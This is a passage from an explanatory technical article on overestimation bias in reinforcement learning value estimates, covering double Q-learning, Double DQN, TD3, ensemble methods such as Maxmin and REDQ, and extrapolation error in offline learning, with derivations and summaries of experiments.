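More experience helps, but a fixed learning rate prevents the errors from disappearing. With a rate of 0.1, an estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23, however many rewards the agent observes. If the agent tried all ten actions equally often, the highest estimate would still average about 0.25, and left would keep looking better than right. But the agent tries the action with the highest estimate most often, and rewards below that estimate bring it down. In the textbook's simulation, which used this learning rate and a 10% chance of a random action,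 Q-learning at first chose left much more often than right. Eventually, it chose left only about five percentage points more often than it should have.

The example also shows how a harmless error can become harmful one step earlier. Suppose that all the action values in a state $x$ are too high by the same amount, $b(x)$. The greedy choice in $x$ does not change. But if an action in some earlier state leads to $x$, bootstrapping makes its value too high by $\gamma b(x)$. Let the better of two actions in that earlier state lead to $x$ and the worse one to $y$. The agent will prefer the worse action if

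$$\gamma\,\big[b(y) - b(x)\big] > \text{the true difference in value between the actions}$$

The inflation is therefore harmless only if it is the same across all the states the agent might reach next, as well as across the actions within each state. It seldom is, because states with many similar actions or noisy rewards tend to have larger errors. An agent can learn to seek out those states for that reason alone. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better.

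Maximization bias differs from the optimism that some algorithms use deliberately to encourage exploration. Under "optimism in the face of uncertainty", the agent gives a bonus to actions it knows little about, or starts with high estimates for all actions. It then tries these actions and either finds that they are good or observes rewards that lower the estimates. The bonus fades as the agent learns, whereas maximization bias can grow. In the roulette experiment, the initial estimate of \$0 was already optimistic for the losing bets, and the updates raised it. After 100,000 trials of every bet, the agent had little left to explore, but its estimates were still many dollars too high.

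### The deadly triad

Bootstrapping can produce absurd values even without maximization bias. Sutton and Barto called the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad" because together they can make value estimates grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) that contains no maximum.

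There are two states, and every reward is 0. The approximator has a single weight $w$. It values the first state at $w$ and the second at $2w$, so the correct weight is 0. The first state leads to the second, which gives it a training target of $2\gamma w$. If the agent updates only the first state, the weight changes in proportion to

$$2\gamma w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

Whenever $\gamma > 0.5$, this pushes $w$ further from zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08, so after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times its original size. Raising the value of the first state also raises the value of the second, and with it the next target. On-policy learning would prevent this growth, because the agent would also update the second state each time it visited that state, and those updates would pull $w$ back towards zero.

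Unlike maximization bias, which pushes values upwards, the error here can grow in either direction, with a positive weight growing towards infinity and a negative one towards minus infinity. An error of any size also grows forever in this example, whereas errors of a fixed size produced a finite overestimate in the one-state calculation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes such divergence to the fact that bootstrapping methods generally do not minimize a fixed objective. The target moves along with the estimate, and each can push the other further away.

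According to *Learning to Play* (2026), concern about divergence led most researchers to focus for some time on linear approximators, which have better guarantees. Yet DQN uses all three parts of the triad and learned to play many Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used $\gamma = 0.99$, so all true values had to lie between −100 and 100. They called it "soft divergence" when an estimate went outside this range.

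No run diverged without limit. Estimates often rose above a million but typically fell back below 100 later in training. Maximization bias alone probably doesn't explain values that high. By the fixed-point formula, an overestimate of a million would require a bias of about 10,000 in every maximum, even though no single reward could exceed 1. A bias that large could arise only if the network's errors had already become enormous.

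Their comparison of update rules helps separate maximization bias from instability. Ordinary Q-learning, without a target network, diverged softly in 61% of runs. The rate fell to 33% in a variant that used a second network to choose the next action but still took that action's value from the network in training. This change reduces maximization bias without making the targets more stable. Taking the values from a target network made training more stable still, even with the ordinary maximum. So the bias contributes to the instability, but an algorithm can overestimate without diverging.

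The experiments also varied each part of the triad:

- **Bootstrapping.** The agent can add up several observed rewards before it uses an estimate for the rest. Thrun and Schwartz had suggested a similar change to reduce overestimation. With ten rewards in place of one, Q-learning's rate of soft divergence fell from 94% to 21%.
- **Off-policy learning.** Some agents replayed steps with large errors more often than others, which moved the training data further from what the policy would encounter. With the strongest version, the rate for Q-learning rose from 52% to 77%. For double Q-learning it rose from 2% to 23%, so reducing the maximization bias had not removed the other source of instability.
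- **Function approximation.** Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. In Q-learning they diverged more, in 67% of runs compared with 53% for small ones, though the larger networks also played better.

Runs with impossible value estimates generally scored lower. But some Q-learning agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, ten times the highest possible true value. Van Hasselt and colleagues infer that these agents overestimated the values of their actions but still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

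## Can separate or multiple value estimates remove the bias?

An agent can avoid maximization bias by keeping two sets of value estimates with independent errors. It chooses an action with one set and takes that action's value from the other, so an error that favours an action in the first set does not affect its value in the second. Van Hasselt called this method the double estimator and built double Q-learning on it.

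### The double estimator

Suppose again that an agent must choose among $n$ options with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$. It now has two unbiased estimates of each value, $V^A_i$ and $V^B_i$, perhaps because it split its observations at random into two halves. The errors in the A estimates are independent of those in the B estimates. The agent finds the option $k$ with the highest A estimate and uses $V^B_k$ as its estimate of the highest true value.

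In the earlier example, two options are each worth 0 and have estimates of +1 or −1. The higher estimate in set A averages 0.5. But whichever option is selected from set A, its estimate in set B is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the double estimator averages 0, the correct value.

Van Hasselt's Lemma 1 states that the double estimator never overestimates on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^B_k\big] \;\le\; \max_i \mu_i$$

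To prove it, note that set A alone determines $k$. Learning that $k = j$ therefore tells us nothing about the errors in set B, and the estimate $V^B_j$ still averages $\mu_j$. Averaging over all the options that set A might select gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^B_k\big] \;=\; \sum_{j} P(k=j)\,\mu_j$$

The double estimator's expected value is a weighted average of the true values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if set A always selects one of the best options. If there is any chance of selecting a worse one, the double estimator is too low on average, though a single estimate may still be too high.

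The shortfall equals the average regret of choosing with set A. In Smith and Winkler's example with options worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate exceeded the best value by 0.22 on average, and the regret was 0.32. A double estimator with two sets of that quality would therefore be 0.32 too low on average, a larger error than the 0.22 it replaces. If the agent had to split its observations to get the two sets, each set would be noisier and the shortfall larger. The double estimator does best when all the options are equally good, which is also when the ordinary maximum does worst.

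### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of action values, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. Each step of learning goes as follows:

1. In state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$ using both tables. Van Hasselt's agents averaged the two values of each action and applied the ε-greedy rule to the averages.
2. The agent receives the reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$.
3. It picks one of the two tables at random to update. Suppose it picks $Q^A$.
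4. It finds the action with the highest value in $s'$ according to that table, $a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')$.
5. It looks up the value of $a^*$ in the other table and updates the first:

$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\,\right]$$

If the agent picks $Q^B$ in step 3, the tables switch roles in steps 4 and 5. Each experience updates only one table, so a lucky reward that raises a value in one doesn't directly change the other. The agent still uses everything it has learned when it acts, because it consults both tables in step 1.

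In the earlier example, the cleaning robot overestimated the value of waiting while charged at 10. If this error is in $Q^A$, which values cleaning at 6, ordinary Q-learning with $Q^A$ gives recharging a target of $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, above its true value of 4. If $Q^B$ holds the correct values of 4 for waiting and 8 for cleaning, double Q-learning still selects waiting with $Q^A$ but values it at 4 with $Q^B$. This removes the overestimate, but the target is now 2, which is too low because $Q^A$ selected the wrong action.

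Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under nearly the same conditions as Q-learning, including infinitely many visits to every state-action pair and learning rates that shrink at the right pace. The rewards must also have finite variance, and both tables must receive infinitely many updates.

The proof compares the double Q-learning target with the ordinary one. They differ by $\gamma\,[Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s',a^*)]$, so the algorithm turns into Q-learning if the two tables come to agree. Let $D = Q^B - Q^A$ be the gap between them, and let $b^*$ be the best action in $s'$ according to $Q^B$. The agent updates each table half the time, so the average change in the gap is

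$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\gamma\big(Q^A(s',b^*) - Q^B(s',a^*)\big) - D(s,a)\Big]$$

The reward cancels. If the difference in the inner brackets is positive, it is at most $Q^A(s',a^*) - Q^B(s',a^*)$, because no action has a higher value in $Q^A$ than $a^*$. That bound is no larger than the largest gap anywhere in the tables. If the difference is negative, the same argument works with $b^*$. So each update, on average, pulls the gap towards a number at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap, and the tables converge to each other.

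Convergence in the limit does not guarantee accurate values during learning. Lemma 1 applies to a single target built from independent estimates, but double Q-learning's two tables learn from each other, so their errors become related. In the grid world with random rewards of −12 and +10, double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36.

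### Double DQN

Training a second network alongside DQN would add to the cost, but DQN already holds two sets of parameters. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore used the target network as the second estimator. In their Double DQN, the network in training, with parameters $\theta$, selects the next action, and the target network, with parameters $\theta^-$, supplies its value:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

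DQN uses the target network $\theta^-$ both to select the next action and to evaluate it. Double DQN selects the action with the online network $\theta$ instead, which adds little computation because DQN already maintains both networks. But the two networks are far from independent, since the target network is an old copy of the online one. Just after each copy they are identical, so Double DQN briefly uses the ordinary Q-learning target.

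Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted rewards that its best policy collected, and found that DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates began to rise sharply. Learning in these two games was much more stable with Double DQN.

They then compared scores using settings tuned for DQN, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. Double DQN raised the median from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%. Its published scores are higher than DQN's in 30 games and lower in 18, and both algorithms scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The score rose from 233% to 617% in Road Runner but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

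In a harder test, each game started from a position that a human expert had reached. The median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, and to 116.7% after tuning. Part of the tuning was to copy the network every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000, so that the two networks were identical less often.

### When low estimates trap the agent

By Lemma 1, removing the upward bias can introduce a downward one. An agent tends to try an overestimated action and discover the mistake, but it may never try an underestimated one. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) showed that underestimation can also impair learning when the agent updates every action, because the estimates can settle at the wrong values.

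Their example has two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 or move to the second state and earn 1. In the second state, both actions earn 1 and keep the agent there. The second state is therefore worth 100, and the first is worth 110 to an agent that always stays. Each update adds independent errors, uniform between −1 and 1, to the action values.

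Suppose the agent values the second state correctly and the first at $V$. The target for leaving is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, and the target for staying is higher by $g = 1.1 + 0.99V - 100$. If $g$ is between 0 and 2, the errors can reverse the order of the two actions, and the agent selects staying with probability

$$p = 1 - \frac{(2-g)^2}{8}$$

If $g$ is larger than 2, it always selects staying. The double estimator values the selected action without further bias, so the new estimate for the first state averages $100 + pg$. Learning stalls when this equals $V$, which happens at three values:

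| Estimated value of the first state | Chance of selecting staying |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

Ren and colleagues call these approximate fixed points. Substituting other values into $100 + pg$ shows that an estimate below 101.159 moves on average towards 100.162, and one above it moves towards 110. An agent that starts with a low estimate sees little difference between staying and leaving, often selects the worse action, and so keeps its estimate low. The estimate of 100.162 is correct in the sense that it is the true value of a policy that stays 62.2% of the time. The agent can escape this trap if a run of lucky errors lifts its estimate past 101.159. Ren and colleagues compare the trap to a saddle point, a flat region that slows down an optimizer.

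The trap exists because a higher target for staying raises the average both by making staying worth more and by making the agent select it more often. A rise of 1 in the target can therefore raise the new estimate by more than 1. Ren and colleagues prove that any algorithm with this property has several fixed points in some environment.

The ordinary maximum lacks this property, though they leave open whether Q-learning can have several fixed points. It can't when the errors don't depend on the estimates, as here, because adding the same errors to two sets of values and taking each maximum never widens the gap between the sets. The argument that gives the Bellman equation a single solution therefore still applies.

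Q-learning has a single fixed point in the same example, but it is a bad one. Both actions in the second state are equally good, and Q-learning adds an average of one third to every maximum there, which accumulates to a value of 133.3 instead of 100. This overestimate makes leaving the first state look attractive. The first state's value comes out at about 133.5, and the agent chooses to stay only about 60% of the time. Double Q-learning can get stuck near that policy, but it can also reach the best one.

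### The smaller of two critics

With continuous actions, an actor trained to choose actions with high estimated values replaces the maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that this training inflates the value estimates even though no formula contains a maximum.

Their proof considers one small step of training for an actor that outputs a single action in each state. Let $\hat{Q}$ be the critic and $Q^\pi$ the true action values. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy after a step in the direction that raises the critic's values fastest, and $\pi^+$ the policy after a step of the same size that raises the true values fastest. If the steps are small enough, then on average over states,

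$$\hat{Q}(s,\hat{\pi}(s)) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(s,\pi^+(s)) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(s,\pi^+(s)) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(s,\hat{\pi}(s))$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat{\pi}$ was updated in the best direction according to the critic, and the last because $\pi^+$ was updated in the best direction according to the true value. The middle one assumes that the critic doesn't undervalue $\pi^+$ on average. Together, they imply that the critic's estimate for $\hat{\pi}$ is at least as high as its true value. A critic with no average error for $\pi^+$ therefore tends to overestimate $\hat{\pi}$, the policy that the agent adopts. The excess may be tiny after one step, but the critic's next targets include it, and the actor is then updated to increase the critic's estimate again.

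Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method, on two simulated walking robots. The critic's average estimate was clearly higher than the returns the policy went on to collect. Double DQN's approach hardly helped, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target networks stay too similar to give independent estimates. Training two actors with two critics, as in double Q-learning, worked better but left some overestimation. The critics learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's values, so in some states the second critic gave an even higher value than the first.

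Their remedy was to take the smaller of the two critics' values:

$$r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$$

Both critics train on this target, and a single actor is trained to maximize the first critic's value estimate. Compared with using the first critic alone, adding the second can lower the target but never raise it.

Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates introduces a downward bias. If both critics had independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and no average error, the smaller value would be $0.56\sigma$ too low on average, just as the larger would be $0.56\sigma$ too high. States where the critics disagree strongly therefore get lower targets, and the actor learns to prefer states whose values are less uncertain. Fujimoto and colleagues accept the downward bias because an actor doesn't seek out actions with low values, so it tends not to pass these errors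 on. However, Ren and colleagues found that using the smaller of two estimates can also produce several fixed points, in a slightly modified version of their example.

The complete algorithm, called TD3, includes two other changes. It updates the actor less often than the critics, so that the critics' values can settle first. It also adds a little random noise to the next action in the target. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the noise gives nearby actions similar values, which stops the actor from exploiting a narrow peak in the critic. On each of seven continuous control tasks, TD3 beat the methods Fujimoto and colleagues compared it with.

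However, using two critics can overcorrect the bias. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a variant of TD3 that uses a weighted mixture of the critics' minimum and average. The user has to choose the weight, which sets the strength of the correction.

### Averages, minima and random subsets

The simplest way to combine more than two estimators is to average each action's values before taking the maximum, as Averaged-DQN does with several past copies of its network. With five equally good actions and normal errors, the bias of a single estimator is 1.16 standard deviations, and averaging ten independent estimators would reduce it to 0.37. Past copies of one network share many of their errors, so the real reduction is smaller. Averaging unbiased estimates can't bias the maximum downward, and Lan, Pan and colleagues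 (2020) point out in *Maxmin Q-learning* that averaging a finite number of estimators never removes the overestimation completely.

Their own method takes the lowest of $K$ estimates for each action, and then the highest of these minima:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,K\}} Q^i(s',a')$$

If $n$ actions have the same true value, and all errors are independent and uniform on $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, the average bias in the target is

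$$\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 - 2t), \qquad t = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{j}{j + 1/K}$$

With one estimator, $t = 1/(n+1)$, and this becomes Thrun and Schwartz's formula. As $K$ grows, $t$ approaches 1 and the bias approaches $-\gamma\varepsilon$, the largest possible underestimate. The table gives the bias in units of $\gamma\varepsilon$.

| Estimators | 2 actions | 5 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
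| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.52 | −0.40 |

Three estimators remove the bias almost exactly when there are five actions, but ten actions require four estimators. No single number of estimators suits every state, because some states have many equally good actions and others have one that is clearly best.

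The number of estimators also affects the variance of the target. If the estimators share a fixed amount of data, each is noisier than one trained on all of it, but taking their minimum reduces the variance. Lan and colleagues calculate that, for a single action, the minimum of eight or more estimators has lower variance than one estimator trained on all the data. With eight estimators, though, their formula gives an unbiased target only when there are about 160 equally good actions. An agent with the usual handful of actions therefore has to trade lower variance against bias.

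Randomized ensembled double Q-learning (REDQ) separates the effects on bias and variance by training an ensemble of $N$ critics but using the smallest value from a random subset of only $M$ of them for each target. For the tabular version with a maximum over actions, *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the average bias depends on $M$ and not on $N$ if the errors are independent and have zero mean. The bias starts positive and falls as $M$ increases, eventually becoming negative if the errors are bounded. A larger $N$ makes the ensemble's average less variable without changing the bias. An ensemble of ten with subsets of two would therefore have the same bias as the row for two estimators in the table, whereas Maxmin with ten estimators would underestimate heavily.

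The order of the minimum and maximum also matters. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors*, also consider taking each estimator's maximum first and then the smallest of these maxima. The result is never lower than Maxmin's, and they expect it to tend towards overestimation.

In *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024) set the correction directly by averaging several estimates and subtracting a margin before taking the maximum. The margin can be any size, whereas the number of estimators must be a whole number. They prove that the values still converge to $Q^*$ if the margin shrinks to zero over time. When the values are stored in a table, their formula subtracts the same amount from every action's value, so it lowers the target without changing which action has the highest value.

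| Method | Value used in the target | What sets the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | One table's value for the other table's best action | How often the selecting table picks a worse action |
| TD3 | Smaller of two critics for the actor's action | The critics' disagreement, against the actor's pull towards their errors |
| Averaging | Highest average value | The error that remains after averaging |
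| Maxmin | Highest of the minima over all estimators | The number of estimators |
| REDQ | Smallest value in a random subset of critics | The size of the subset |
| Robust averaging | Highest average value, less a margin | The margin and the number of estimators |

REDQ also provides evidence about which errors do harm. Chen and colleagues updated their critics 20 times per environment step to learn more from limited experience, but *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that frequent updates also increase overestimation. Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with two alternatives that made the same number of updates: soft actor-critic, a popular method that uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, and an ensemble that simply averaged its critics' estimates. They measured the average error in the estimates for the states and actions that each policy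 visited, and how much the error varied across those states and actions.

In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, REDQ learned significantly faster than both soft actor-critic and the averaging method. REDQ's estimates were slightly too low throughout most of training, by nearly the same amount everywhere. Soft actor-critic's error fluctuated during training and differed greatly between states. Averaging made the errors more even and improved performance, but not to REDQ's level. Chen and colleagues argue that evenness matters as much as the average error, since an equal error in every value leaves the choice of action unchanged. The comparison supports this but doesn't quite prove it, because the methods differed in both evenness and average error. REDQ's drawback is the computation needed to train ten critics.

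### Is correction still worthwhile?

Double DQN corrects only part of the bias. To test whether correcting more of it would improve the algorithm, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained two value functions, as in the original double Q-learning. Each function selects actions for its own targets and takes their values from the other. Each update uses a different sample of past steps for each function. The two functions share all their hidden layers and differ only in the output layer, which saves computation and lets each benefit from what the other learns.

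Researchers trained Deep Double Q-learning and Double DQN five times on each of 57 Atari games. Double DQN still overestimated action values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. According to the revised version of the paper, Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and performed better in 47. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was 31% higher. So a decade after Double DQN, correcting more of the bias still improved results in most games.

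Deep Double Q-learning also made half as many training updates, which could have explained the improvement. But Double DQN did not score better when it also made fewer updates. With the usual number of updates, Deep Double Q-learning scored lower than with half as many, but still overestimated less than Double DQN.

Making the functions more separate lowered the estimates further but did not keep raising the scores. With two completely separate networks, the algorithm often underestimated action values, and its advantage over Double DQN fell from 31% to 23%. An intermediate design, with shared early layers and separate later ones, overestimated less than the original and scored about as well.

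Nagarajan and colleagues also tried giving each function its own replay buffer, so that no step trained both. In a test on 11 games, this brought the shared network's estimates closer to the truth but made its scores slightly worse. The separate networks' estimates fell even further, and their scores dropped substantially. Each network now had to learn from half the stored experience. Independent errors require separate data and parameters, which also make each function harder to learn.

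These results apply to games with a few discrete actions, and Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the algorithm does not transfer easily to methods like TD3. Other work still corrects the bias explicitly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* builds on TD3, and *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) uses ensembles for problems with several agents. These examples don't show that the systems would fail without the correction.

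Overestimation is useful in some environments. Lan and colleagues modified the textbook example in which going right ends the episode with no reward and going left leads to a state with many noisy rewards. In their version, that state has eight actions, and each reward is a fixed mean plus an error between −1 and 1. When the mean was −0.1, going left was the wrong choice, and double Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Raising the mean to +0.1 made left the right choice. Q-learning learned fastest in that case, Maxmin learned more slowly, and double Q-learning settled on a worse policy.

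Lemma 1 doesn't fully explain double Q-learning's failure, because the eight actions are equally good, so the double estimator should be unbiased. A likely reason is that the agent stops trying actions after a few bad rewards, so estimates that are too low last longer than those that are too high. Overestimation counteracts this by drawing the agent back to the noisy state, where it receives more rewards and learns that left is better. This helps only if the agent can try the actions it overestimates.

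## Why is the problem worse when the data are fixed?

An online agent that overestimates an action tends to choose it, gets less reward than it expected, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent can't try actions during training, so an overestimate persists unless the dataset contradicts it. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the error in the estimated values of state-action pairs that the dataset does not cover.

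These errors can go in either direction, but taking the maximum tends to select the high ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the offline counterpart of the overestimation in DQN, with the added difficulty that the selected action may be missing from the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that training involves unfamiliar actions but no unfamiliar states, because the next states in the targets come from the dataset. Unfamiliar states can appear later, when the finished policy acts.

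### One recorded action and nine guesses

Suppose a state has ten actions. One is worth 10, the dataset contains thousands of records of it, and the agent's estimate of its value is exact. The other nine are worth 8 each, and the dataset has no record of them. The network still estimates their values by generalizing from other states and actions. Suppose the errors in these nine estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 3.

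The recorded action has the highest estimate only if all nine guesses are below 10, which happens about 7% of the time. The highest estimate averages 12.5, but the action the agent picks is worth 8.15 on average, less than the 10 it would have earned by repeating the recorded action.

Ten times as many records of the same action would not change any of these figures, but an online agent would try the action it overrated and learn that it is worth about 8. The agent might then try another overrated action, but if correcting one estimate did not change the others, it would settle on the best action after at most nine mistakes.

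A double estimator whose two networks had independent errors would lower the average value in the target from 12.5 to 8.15, and the target would now be too low. The first network, which selects the action, would still pick a wrong one 93% of the time.

Independence is also unlikely. Two networks with the same design, trained on the same dataset, have to fill the same gaps and may fill them in similar ways. Suppose their errors for each unrecorded action are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The second network then repeats, on average, a fraction $\rho$ of the first one's error, and the double estimator averages $8.15 + 4.36\rho$:

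| Correlation between the networks' errors | Average value in the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.15 |
| 0.5 | 10.32 |
| 0.8 | 11.63 |
| 1 | 12.50 |

If the two networks' errors are perfectly correlated, the second network removes none of the overestimation. Taking the smaller of two critics' values doesn't help either, because if both extrapolate to 14, the smaller value is also 14. Nor does training each network on half of the dataset, since neither half contains the missing actions.

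### Three sources of error

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three related causes. The example above illustrates one of them, absent data. When a state-action pair is missing from the dataset, the quality of its value estimate depends on how many similar pairs the dataset contains and how well the network generalizes from them. If the dataset contains no similar pairs, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.

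Another cause is a biased model of transitions. The Bellman equation averages over every possible next state, but an offline agent can average only over the next states in its records. If a hospital gave a drug to two patients in a certain condition and both recovered, an agent trained on those records would learn that the drug always works. More observations would reduce this bias, but the agent can't collect them.

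The remaining cause is that the training loss is an average over the dataset, so it gives the most weight to common state-action pairs, even if the learned policy rarely chooses them. If the policy often chooses an action that makes up only 0.1% of the records, the network's value estimate for that action can be badly wrong while barely increasing the loss. Giving those records more weight can help, but it can't make up for missing data.

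### How the error spreads

For a finite problem with values in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error. Let $Q^\pi$ be the true action values of a policy $\pi$, and let $Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ be the values computed from the dataset $\mathcal{B}$. They define the error as

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(s,a)$$

so a negative $\epsilon$ is an overestimate. Let $p(s')$ be the true probability that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to $s'$, let $\hat p(s')$ be the proportion of the dataset's records of $(s,a)$ that lead there, and let $r(s')$ be the reward for that step. Let $\hat V(s')$ be the average of $Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ in $s'$ over the actions that $\pi$ chooses there, and $\bar\epsilon(s')$ the average of $\epsilon$ over the same actions. Writing out the Bellman equation for each set of values and subtracting gives

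$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon(s,a) ={}& \sum_{s'}\big[p(s')-\hat p(s')\big]\big[r(s')+\gamma \hat V(s')\big]\\ &+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar\epsilon(s')\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the new error at this pair. For each next state, it multiplies the error in the transition probability by the outcome's value estimated from the dataset, which is the reward plus the discounted value of continuing with $\pi$. An error in the probability therefore matters most when the outcome is very good or very bad. The second line is the error carried back from the next states. It averages their errors, using the true transition probabilities and the policy's choice of actions, and discounts the average by $\gamma$.

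To see both terms at work, suppose the drug really cures half of the patients. Recovery leads to a state worth 10 and failure to one worth 0, there is no immediate reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Both of the dataset's two records are recoveries. If the values of the next states are correct, nothing is inherited, and

$$\epsilon = (0.5-1)(0.9\times 10) + (0.5-0)(0.9\times 0) = -4.5$$

The drug's value estimated from the dataset is 9, twice its true value of 4.5. An earlier action, such as a diagnostic test, might always lead to this decision and have thousands of records. Its transition probabilities are correct, so its first term is zero. But if the policy then gives the drug, the test's estimated value has an error of $0.9 \times (-4.5) = -4.05$. An action's estimated value can therefore be wrong despite plentiful data about that action, if the policy later does something the dataset represents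 poorly.

Q-learning never updates the table entry for a state-action pair that is missing from the dataset. The analysis treats such a pair as ending the episode with a reward equal to its initial estimate, whatever that was. In a deterministic environment, a single record gives a pair's transition exactly, so missing pairs are the only source of error.

The formula covers absent data and biased transitions in a table, and a network adds further errors. Those errors can grow with the values themselves. Suppose the only recorded action in a state earns 1 and leads back to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always taking it is worth 100. Let the network value an unrecorded action, which is really worse, at 5% more than the recorded one. If $q$ is the estimate for the recorded action, its training target is

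$$1 + 0.99 \times 1.05\,q = 1 + 1.0395\,q$$

If the estimate starts at zero and each round sets it equal to the target, it reaches about 1,200 after 100 rounds and 59,000 after 200. The estimate has no limit because the error grows in proportion to $q$. Online, the agent would try the unrecorded action and discover that it isn't 5% better.

### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested offline learning in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They used the actor-critic method DDPG both to collect the data and to learn from them. The offline agent started from its own random parameters and never added to the data. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and compared the critic's estimates with the returns that the offline agent's policy collected.

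In the "final buffer" experiment, an agent trained for a million steps with random noise added to its actions at five times the usual setting, so that the dataset would include a wide variety of states and actions. A second agent then trained on all the stored steps. In the "concurrent" experiment, two agents trained at the same time from one shared buffer, but only one acted in the environment. In the "imitation" experiment, a fully trained expert agent collected a million steps for the offline agent.

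| Experiment | Source of the data | Offline agent's performance | Its value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A whole training run with heavy noise | Much worse than the agent that collected the data | Highly unstable |
| Concurrent | The other agent's training run, shared as it happened | Much worse in every trial | Diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable |
| Imitation | A trained expert | Failed to learn | Diverged rapidly |

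The concurrent result is especially striking because both agents used the same algorithm and data. They differed in their initial parameters, and only one of them acted. When the acting agent overrated an action, it was likely to try that action and add the outcome to the buffer. The other agent overrated different actions, which the acting agent did not try, so the buffer did not contain their outcomes.

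### Why expert data are no protection

Expert data contain good actions but hardly any bad ones, so training does little to lower the value estimates for bad actions. In the imitation experiment, the offline agent soon began taking actions the expert would not have taken, because its critic overestimated their values. Behaviour cloning, which does not estimate values, performed best on the same data.

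A small example in the paper shows how perfect demonstrations can lead to a bad policy. In state 1, action B earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. Neither action earns a reward in state 2, but A leads back to state 1 while B keeps the agent in state 2. The optimal policy is therefore to choose B in state 1 and A in state 2, and the dataset contains one record of each of these steps.

The learner in this example uses kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over records of the same action in similar states. There is only one record of each action, so the method gives each action the same value in both states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it values B at 5.26 and A at 4.74, which are exactly right for the recorded steps. But B also gets 5.26 in state 2, where its true value is 4.26, so the agent chooses B there and never earns another reward.

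This method never uses an extrapolated value in a training target, so taking the maximum causes harm only when the agent acts. In DQN, the same error would also enter the targets and could make the estimates grow without limit.

Fujimoto and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar actions with ensembles of four and ten networks. Using the expert data from Hopper, they trained an actor to choose the actions on which the networks disagreed least. If disagreement had been a perfect measure of uncertainty, the actor would have copied the expert. The value estimates became stable, but neither ensemble kept the actor to the expert's actions. Both performed worse than their own method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which limits the agent to actions resembling those in the data.

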